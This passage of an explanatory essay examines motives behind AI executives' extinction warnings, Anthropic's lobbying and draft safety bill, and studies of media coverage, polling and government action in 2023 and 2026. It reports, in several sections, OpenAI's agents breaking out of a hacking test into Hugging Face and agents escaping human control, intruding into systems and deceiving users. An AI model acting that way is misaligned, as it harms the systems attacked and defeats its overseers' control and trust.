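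This is plausible as an account of who might benefit, but less convincing as an account of what the companies are trying to do, and some of the evidence against it comes from Serazio himself. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, with the companies offering help with book clubs and fan letters. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, calls the warnings a massive failure if they are meant as marketing, because they prompt politicians to call for hearings and for pauses in data-centre construction just when the companies need to grow fast enough to justify their valuations.

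Investors and the public may react differently to the same warnings. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger, in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, thinks that when Sam Altman predicted mass job losses, he in effect told investors not to miss out, and also fed public anger against data centres. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), so years of warnings did not frighten investors away. The warnings may or may not have attracted investors, because the company's revenue and its models' abilities would also explain the price.

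### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* is regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column, cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk airlines in 40 years. An audit costs roughly the same for a large company as for a startup, so the large company can easily pay for it and the startup may not be able to. On this theory, company leaders' warnings create demand for audits by frightening the public.

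Another version of this criticism concerns the leaders' agreement to slow down. If the leading companies all improve their models at an agreed pace, none overtakes another, which is why competition law normally forbids such agreements and why Amodei wants the government's help with one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also questions whether the inspectors would be independent. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for the role. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it has received funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister Daniela.

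The claim about startups is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own proposals. The safety framework it published in June 2026 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small startups would be exempt. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* concluded that the framework would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. Anthropic also praised the exemptions for small companies when it endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety disclosures.

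But startups are less serious competitors than the "open-weight" models Von Thun points to, which anyone can download, modify and run cheaply on their own machines. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that these trail the best closed American models by only about four months. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a government power to block dangerous models would burden open-weight developers more than Anthropic. That would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, whether or not it sought one.

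The people making the capture charge have interests too. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) traces much of September's campaign against AI safety groups to industry insiders and political organisations that want AI left unregulated. That is a reason to check their claims, but it leaves the question about METR's funding open.

### Shifting responsibility to the machine

Warning about a dangerous future machine can make the company building it look like an observer of the danger rather than its cause. Matthew Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, calls imagining a villainous machine the "Skynet fallacy", after the computer in the *Terminator* films. Butterick is a lawyer who represents plaintiffs against AI companies in eight copyright cases over generative AI. He thinks a catastrophe is possible, but from engineers failing to align a system properly. In his view,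 stories about rogue machines mainly give people an outlet for their fear and don't suggest any realistic change in policy.

The Hugging Face breach can be read as a case of uncontrollable technology or of ordinary negligence. Amodei described OpenAI's agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective", but one could also say that OpenAI ran a hacking test in an environment that failed to contain it. Alberto mentions both readings and sets the choice between them aside as irrelevant to his argument, though it would be nearly decisive for a court deciding who pays.

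Yet the charge of dodging responsibility does not fit Amodei well. He mainly argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers do, and he wrote that every company should behave as if the breach had been its own. Townhall pointed out that his September essay left out product liability. He addressed it in the November sequel, writing that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that a company that has complied with AI law should still be open to lawsuits. But he wants companies to pay only when they have failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful, would cost Anthropic more.

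### Rewards for people who leave

Big Technology argues that warnings do far more for the people who resign than for their employers, because those who resign can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September drew attention, had been at Anthropic for at most four months, according to a Townhall column. The column also reports that he received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, and that the first three accounts to spread his posts belonged to groups funded through another investor, Jaan Tallinn. These links show that the AI safety world is small and that a few donors fund much of it, but not that anyone asked Coxon to resign.

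A prospective whistleblower also cannot count on fame, since most resignations get no coverage, and a person who wanted money would usually do better to stay. In any case, this explanation covers only people who leave, and doesn't explain why Altman or Amodei would issue warnings while still in their jobs.

### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander made the most systematic attack on the strategic explanations for these warnings. He calls it clearly false that companies are seeking hype or regulatory capture, or trying to distract people from nearer harms. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

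For the outside experts, he cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and a list of names. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism in 2023, the year Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50 percent. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic among the three "godfathers", now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and one would expect him to warn about AI too if such warnings helped sell it.

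This refutes the idea that the companies invented the worry. It does less to explain why an executive repeats it in an interview shortly before a share sale, since a company can profit from a concern that others hold sincerely. Alexander also writes that company employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, but he gives no comparable figure for employees, and several of the people he counts as outsiders had recently worked for the companies. Phillips has better examples of people outside the industry, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, though Bailey warned about the banks' systems, not extinction.

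Alexander has documentary evidence of the leaders' early views. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a debate, 62 pages long in transcript, with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and on a podcast that year he worried about getting rival organisations to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired a public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI avoid a "catastrophic" arms race by building a coalition of laboratories, which would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

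Amodei was already concerned about AI in 2013, when nobody was preparing for a share sale in 2026, so it is very hard to maintain that he made up his concern for commercial reasons. But commercial reasons could still have influenced when he chose to publicise it. Amodei now writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. That argument is reasonable, but it also means that he came round to slowing down when Anthropic was in the lead, which is when a purely selfish executive would have done so. The timing therefore doesn't show whether he was sincere or selfish. Altman's motives are even harder to judge, since his public estimate of the danger rose and fell between 2015 and 2026. The Hedley story, which Alexander tells to show Amodei's sincerity, ends with the business faction usually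 getting its way, which suggests that a company may behave like any other even if its leader is sincere.

The last step of the argument, that the plot would defeat itself, is a good objection to the idea of a deliberate plan. A marketing department trying to sell office software would not choose a message that leads senators to propose banning it. It is a weaker objection to Serazio, whose account does not require a plan. The harm and benefit of a warning also fall on different parties. A backlash against data centres hurts every AI company, while a reputation for honesty mostly benefits the executive who spoke up, so an individual company may gain from a warning that damages the industry.

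### Ball's objection

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. It was helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and by journalists and politicians with little practice in questioning technologists. The industry encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else. Ball thinks these men have come to believe the myth, so proof of their sincerity would do little to weaken his argument. In his view, the extinction warning follows from the myth, because only a work of genius could be so dangerous. The belief that technical progress is inevitable then makes the danger look like something that happens to the industry rather than something it causes. Ball wants to challenge this framing, which people accept without noticing when they argue over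 whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent.

His best evidence is the coverage in September, when the world's media reported a 27-year-old junior researcher's claim as news, largely because he had worked on the technology. Philosophers had been making the same claim for years. Knowing how to train a language model helps somewhat in judging what such models will do next, but not much in predicting how governments, criminals and power grids would respond.

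Ball is less convincing when he says that the industry imposed the story. He mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling AI. The companies inherited the story and gave it a much larger audience. The framing argument also can't establish whether the story is true. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, regardless of how the event is described.

### What the companies have lobbied for

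Lobbying is easier to observe than private motives, and Anthropic has generally supported binding rules on itself. It backed SB 53 and, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, a Massachusetts safety bill that OpenAI objected to. OpenAI wanted the state to consider a requirement like one in an Illinois bill. Anthropic's June framework would let governments block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe and would fine companies in proportion to their worldwide revenue. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the framework would bring new accusations that Anthropic uses fear as marketing and is trying to lock in its dominance.

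OpenAI moved in the same direction after Coxon's resignation. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published an essay calling for mandatory national safety rules and endorsing four California bills, according to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* in Malone News, a partisan newsletter hostile to both companies. Lehane wrote in the essay's title that the "AI policy window" was open.

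On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises its terms. Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and admit outside evaluators. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster, defined as more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

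Safety advocates were furious, and Mowshowitz collected their objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the bill would make it even harder for a court to stop a dangerous model, since the department would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He was struck that evaluators would not need a government licence, because companies will tend to pick the cheapest and least troublesome of the unlicensed evaluators. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, quoted Anthropic's own June position that Congress should override state laws only with a rigorous federal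 regime. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the grounds for blocking a model left out present harms such as AI-powered fraud.

Some of this had already appeared in a bipartisan draft in June, which defined catastrophic risk with the same figures, 50 people or $1 billion, and would have frozen some state laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). However, that draft did require licensed auditors. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had taken its threshold from California law and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states unconstrained. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz prints the reply in *Anthropic Does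 Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and welcomes one improvement, a power to halt a model that a company is using only internally.

Anthropic's draft bill looks more like an attempt to protect its own freedom to operate than an attempt at regulatory capture. A company trying to crush its rivals would want strict licensing and a powerful regulator, but Anthropic asked for a weak regulator and no licences. It had a particular reason to want that freedom, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock thought a sincere safety advocate might limit emergency powers for fear that a president would abuse them. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic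 was more afraid of a government that could stop it at will than of the technology it calls extremely dangerous. The bill's text is compatible with either reading, but both weaken the case of conservative critics who accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation.

Six weeks later, Amodei went further in a November essay, proposing that federal law mainly set a minimum that states may exceed, that regulators be able to block training as well as release, and that a speed limit apply to AI that improves itself. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Mowshowitz credits the company with letting in outside evaluators, but reports that they have not received the full employee-like access it promised, partly because it has trade secrets to protect. Anthropic has also spent at least $90,000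 in a year lobbying in California for policies that favour data centres, according to Mother Jones, though a company that wants to slow down would not obviously need such policies.

### Costly signals

A *costly signal* is an act that is credible because an insincere person would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much such an act should count. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 AI company insiders truly fear extinction and 1,000 only pretend to, so a listener who knows nothing else about an insider should put the chance that they are sincere at 50 percent.

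| What the insider does | Sincere people who do it | Insincere people who do it | Chance that the insider is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of extinction in an interview | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Resigns, giving up valuable equity | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Resigns, keeping the equity and gaining a media career | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Stays in the job | 900 | 975 | 48% |

The last column shows what share of the people who take each action are sincere, which is 50 out of 55 for the first resignation. Such a resignation is rare even among the sincere, but it is ten times rarer among the insincere, and only that ratio matters. An executive's interview barely changes the listener's estimate of sincerity, because it requires almost no sacrifice and many insincere people would give one. The bottom row shows that if few sincere people ever resign, Amodei's decision to stay is almost no evidence against his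 sincerity.

Real cases are less clear. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although Alexander notes that this could have cost him $2 million. His refusal is informative because he took that risk before he knew how it would turn out. Alexander also wrote that Coxon had probably given up millions. A month later Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, so he had evidently kept some of it. The pledge is also a costly signal if he carries it out. Anthropic's six-week delay is a costly signal from a company in a close race, but outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what the schedule would otherwise have been.

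Even a perfect signal of sincerity shows only what someone believes. Big Technology calls the 10 percent estimates of extinction guesswork that looks like mathematics, and giving up a fortune does not make such an estimate more accurate. Phillips recalls sincere predictions of disaster from overpopulation, nanotechnology and the Large Hadron Collider, none of which came true. Equally, a danger could be real even if a chief executive warned of it only to raise the share price.

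A statement can also change government policy for reasons that have little to do with its author's motives. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* (1906) to show how badly Chicago's meatpacking companies treated their workers. As Malone News recounts, the meat horrified readers instead, and Congress passed an inspection law within months. The big meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it opened European markets to them, and they persuaded Congress to keep taxpayers paying for it.

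## Effects on news coverage and public opinion

Most people learn of technology leaders' warnings about AI from the news. For a warning to change public opinion this way, editors have to give the danger more space or describe it differently, and that coverage has to make readers more concerned. Researchers have measured AI coverage and public opinion about AI many times since 2022, but almost none of these measurements can separate the effect of one statement from that of other events.

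### What would show that a statement caused a change

To show that an open letter changed news coverage or public opinion, a researcher would need regular article counts or polls from before and after its publication. The researcher would also need a comparison topic that the letter did not mention but that other AI news would affect in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers print 20 articles a week about AI and extinction before a letter and 50 a week after it, while articles about AI and copyright go from 40 to 100 a week over the same period. Both counts are now two and a half times as high, so a general rise in interest in AI explains the increase in extinction articles as well as the letter does.

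Even a good comparison topic can't isolate a letter's effect on coverage if another event affects only the letter's subject. For example, if an AI system breaks into a company's computers, there will be more articles about losing control of AI but few more about copyright. King, Schneer and White avoided this problem in their experiment on American media outlets by picking publication dates at random. Organisers of open letters, however, tend to publish when people are already talking about AI, so coverage would probably have grown even without the letters.

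The effects of the 2023 warnings are hard to separate from those of new AI models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 a week before the pause letter. The effects of the September 2026 warnings are even harder to isolate. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes Jacob Coxon's resignation alongside a growing number of reports of AI agents escaping human control, breaking into other systems and deceiving users. A week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei's essay came out four days after the resignation.

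For the poll in that article's headline, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill, and 68 percent supported it. The firm published the result the day after Coxon resigned, so it almost certainly did most of its interviews before anyone had heard of him, though a reader could easily assume the interviews came later.

### News coverage

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on the 2023 period. It compares news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall. In every sentence that mentioned AI, software labelled the kinds of situation the words described. For example, "warned" gets the label Warning, which includes a speaker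 and a topic. Linguists call these labels frames, though they are much smaller than frames in Entman's sense.

After the launch, the average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. The share with at least one expression of danger, a group that included warnings, crime, weapons and deception, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warnings became roughly three times as common. That means about 50 articles a month mentioned danger before the launch and 377 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, the later number would have been 317. So about four-fifths of the increase in articles mentioning danger came from the growth in AI coverage as a whole, and the rest from a change in what the articles said.

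Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 of the danger sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the growth came from specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. But the share describing very broad or unspecified threats also doubled, from about 15 to about 30 percent. Reports of elite statements would probably fall into this category.

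The study cannot show how much the statements contributed. It divides the year at ChatGPT's launch, so the pause letter falls in the second half along with GPT-4 and other events. The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement came out. The researchers also found their articles through Google, which may favour recent ones and so exaggerate the growth.

Famous signatories seem to suit the way journalists cover AI. In the articles published after the launch, journalists quoted people more often and wrote more about executives and political leaders. Ryazanov and colleagues also cite earlier research on 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space and experts from industry did better than academics.

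Extinction was still a small part of the coverage over a longer period. For a study of 27 countries, Allaham and colleagues gathered articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and had the language model GPT-4o summarise every harm that each article attributed to AI. This produced 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 articles. Existential risk came fifth of six categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
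|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can mention several harms. Existential risk appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East, in 9 percent of articles. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more than left-leaning ones (9.1 versus 6.8 percent).

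The ranking is less reliable than these percentages suggest. The researchers started with twelve categories but dropped six, including concentration of power, because GPT-4o could not label them well enough. Existential risk might have ranked lower than fifth if they had counted all twelve. When they checked GPT-4o against human labels, they found that it had put about 15 percent of the harms in a plainly wrong category. The sample contains only English-language articles from free websites, with none from Latin America, and the researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted. Counting articles also gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story.

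The bigger problem for judging the effect of elite statements is that the study combines almost three years of news. Editors might have published most of the extinction stories in the spring of 2023, or a few every week throughout, and the share would be 7 percent either way.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, used a different list of risks to examine coverage in six countries over the same period. The category for failures and dangers of AI systems themselves was again not among the leading ones, although it also includes ordinary unreliability. Within it, right-leaning American outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. The two studies used the same news database and probably many of the same articles, so the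 second only weakly confirms the first.

### Public opinion

Three days after the extinction statement came out, the think tank Rethink Priorities began surveying Americans about it. Jamie E and David_Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, estimated from 2,407 responses that 59 percent of adults agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. This does not show that the statement persuaded anyone, since respondents read it in the survey and might have agreed with it just as readily a month earlier.

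The same survey contains a better test, a question about how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, which Rethink Priorities had also asked in April. The share who worried only a little or not at all was 71 percent in April and 68 percent in June. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement both fell between the surveys, and both should have increased worry. Since worry hardly rose, neither can have had much immediate effect on it. However, some people may not have heard the news within three days, and a person can believe in a danger without worrying about it every day.

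For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities later asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said other problems mattered more, and many of them mentioned climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older ones. Another 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent thought it was not a threat yet. One respondent pointed out that Siri could not reliably take down text messages. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which the drafters had included to show how serious the risk was. Some of them might have agreed with a statement without it.

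Small differences in polling method can change the results more than months of news. In April 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose from verbal answers, 66 percent thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage instead, and the median answer was 15 percent. The most common answer was about 1 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 26 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70 percent of the 1,001 voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll agreed with the extinction statement, 11 points more than Rethink Priorities had found a month earlier.

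Comparing the 59 percent figure from 2023 with the polls of autumn 2026 is therefore risky, because those polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

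Far fewer people expect AI to destroy humanity than are concerned that it might. Politico polled 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September, just after Amodei's essay appeared. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers.

Much of this fear predated September. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025, in which 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

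The most useful recent polls are from Reuters and Ipsos, which asked the same question just before and just after the September warnings. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 36 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society in August and 39 percent in late September, the highest share since the series began in March. The second poll had 1,277 respondents, and the first presumably had a similar number, so the three-point rise could easily be chance. In September, only 11 percent called AI a positive thing, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow its development, against 13 percent who thought it would be bad. The warnings had reached most of the public, with 69 percent saying they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but they changed its general view of AI slightly at most. The repeated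 question was not about extinction, so people may have changed their minds about that without changing their answer.

The change is clearer over several years. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, has repeatedly asked samples of a few hundred Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Because the question does not mention AI, it measures which dangers are on people's minds better than most polls do. Otto, in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, reports that 7 percent named AI in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the latest round. Otto calls the method rough because some people did not take the questions seriously, but the rise from 7 to 24 percent is too large to be chance. The extinction statement came out between the April 2023 and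 April 2024 rounds, and the rise between those rounds could be chance, so the series gives no sign that the statement had an unusual effect.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through both statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If the figures are relative to the highest peak, as public search data usually are, the later peak could hide a small rise in 2023, but that rise would still have been much smaller than the response to the suicides.

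News may also shape opinion less on AI than on other scientific subjects. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports that people's media habits predicted their views of AI far less well than their views of climate science. People may judge AI from their own experience with it, or most outlets may give such a similar impression of AI that the choice of outlet matters little.

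### Tests of persuasion

Researchers can separate a warning's effect from that of other events by measuring people's views before and after showing it to them. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes such a test by the Existential Risk Observatory with 500 American and Dutch adults. Each read or watched one of ten media items, including a video of Elon Musk and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

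The test had no control group, and people answered the same question twice in one sitting. Some probably guessed what the researchers were looking for and raised their estimates accordingly. The test also did not measure how long the effect lasted, so it shows little more than that a warning can change what people say immediately after seeing it.

Kestin and Soares's study of a Harvard event has similar weaknesses. At the event, in March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then put counterarguments to him. Of the about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to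 70 percent.

The change was smaller than it sounds. People chose from seven ranges, and the median rose by one range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The mean rose by only about 6 points, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

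The audience was also very unlike the public, since its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed with the extinction statement. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The results for newcomers are the most relevant to elite statements, because a famous name mainly helps to reach people who have not heard the argument, but there were only 15 newcomers, too few to rely on.

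In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

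This fits with the earlier tests, because a video can raise someone's estimate of the danger without giving them a reason to write to Congress. The method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message might have moved some people. It also relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour, which are often unreliable. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about losing their jobs saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely thought of political action. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations that want the public to demand regulation, so they have a reason to find out what works, but also to prefer messages that mobilise people over ones that inform them.

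They suggest that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no experience of anything similar. The survey did not test these explanations. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have used experiments to examine a separate question, whether such warnings make people care less about present harms.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

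The nearest thing to a test of technology executives as messengers is a series of focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

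This suggests that a real incident persuades people better than an executive's opinion, at least among conservatives. But Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it also changed the script in other ways, dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants in July had supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people may still support regulation even if an executive fails to convince them of the danger.

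Trust in a news outlet may affect how people respond to its coverage of AI risk. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of 350 Americans one of seven media items. The group's *AI x risk in the news* reports that 52 percent of those who read an article in *The Economist* became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with about 30 percent for two items from Fox News. More than 80 percent of the *Economist* group trusted the outlet to some degree, compared with just under 60 percent of the Fox News groups. However, only 50 people saw each item, and the items also differed in length and argument.

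The response to Hawking's warning shows how hard it is to separate the messenger's effect from the message's. CNN's video report on the warning did especially well in the Observatory's first test, and one reader of the results attributed this to his reputation as a genius. Another, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that most of the video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker. An article that was mostly about Hawking did no better than the rest.

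No experiment appears to have given people the same warning of extinction and varied only whether it came from a technology executive, a professor or a politician. Zhang (2026), in *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment with part of this design. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post about a risk from AI on the social network Weibo. The post was randomly attributed to an AI company, scientists, a government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system. Zhang has released the raw data, which include how credible participants found the post and how much they feared AI. These data can show whether Chinese readers believe AI companies more than scientists about AI's risks in general, but not how Americans respond to Musk or Altman, about whom many people already have strong opinions.

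## Effects on governments' priorities

Public worry about AI barely changed after the 2023 statements, but governments moved quickly. Within eight months of the pause letter, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Governments turned to the subject again in the second half of 2026, around the time of the employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation. One can roughly judge how much the warnings mattered by asking which parts of Kingdon's model (the problem, the proposal or the political will) they supplied and which already existed.

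### 2023: from the pause letter to Bletchley Park

Officials already saw AI as a problem before the pause letter of March 2023. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and in October 2022 the White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. ChatGPT then made AI a subject on which most politicians needed a view. The pause letter's signatories added a different fear, that future systems might escape human control, and officials soon heard about it directly from the people building those systems.

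Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, eight weeks after the pause letter and two weeks before the extinction statement. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, with safety standards and independent audits. Many of the questions were about elections, copyright and jobs. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 remark about superhuman intelligence threatening humanity's existence, but guessed that he had been thinking of jobs. Altman's answer was about jobs. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a fellow witness who had signed the pause letter, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared the industry would do significant harm to the world.

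The Senate would almost certainly have held a hearing on ChatGPT that spring without any open letter. Altman mainly contributed a proposal, which carried weight because he ran the company that senators most wanted to regulate. Congress did not act on it. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

The warnings' influence is easier to see in Britain. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and the government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. All three men signed the extinction statement, which came out six days later, and on 7 June Sunak announced the summit. His government had already promised £100 million in April for a taskforce on large general-purpose models, partly to build up British industry. Over the following months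 the taskforce concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The warnings probably did more to change the programme's purpose than to create it.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme dangers: misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, and loss of control. The fourth covered AI's effects on society, including elections, bias and crime. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that mentioned possible catastrophic harm as well as privacy and fairness. Britain might have held an AI summit anyway, but without the warnings, extreme dangers probably would not have taken up three of the four sessions. The dates are not enough to determine whether the public statement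 mattered more than private conversations with its signatories.

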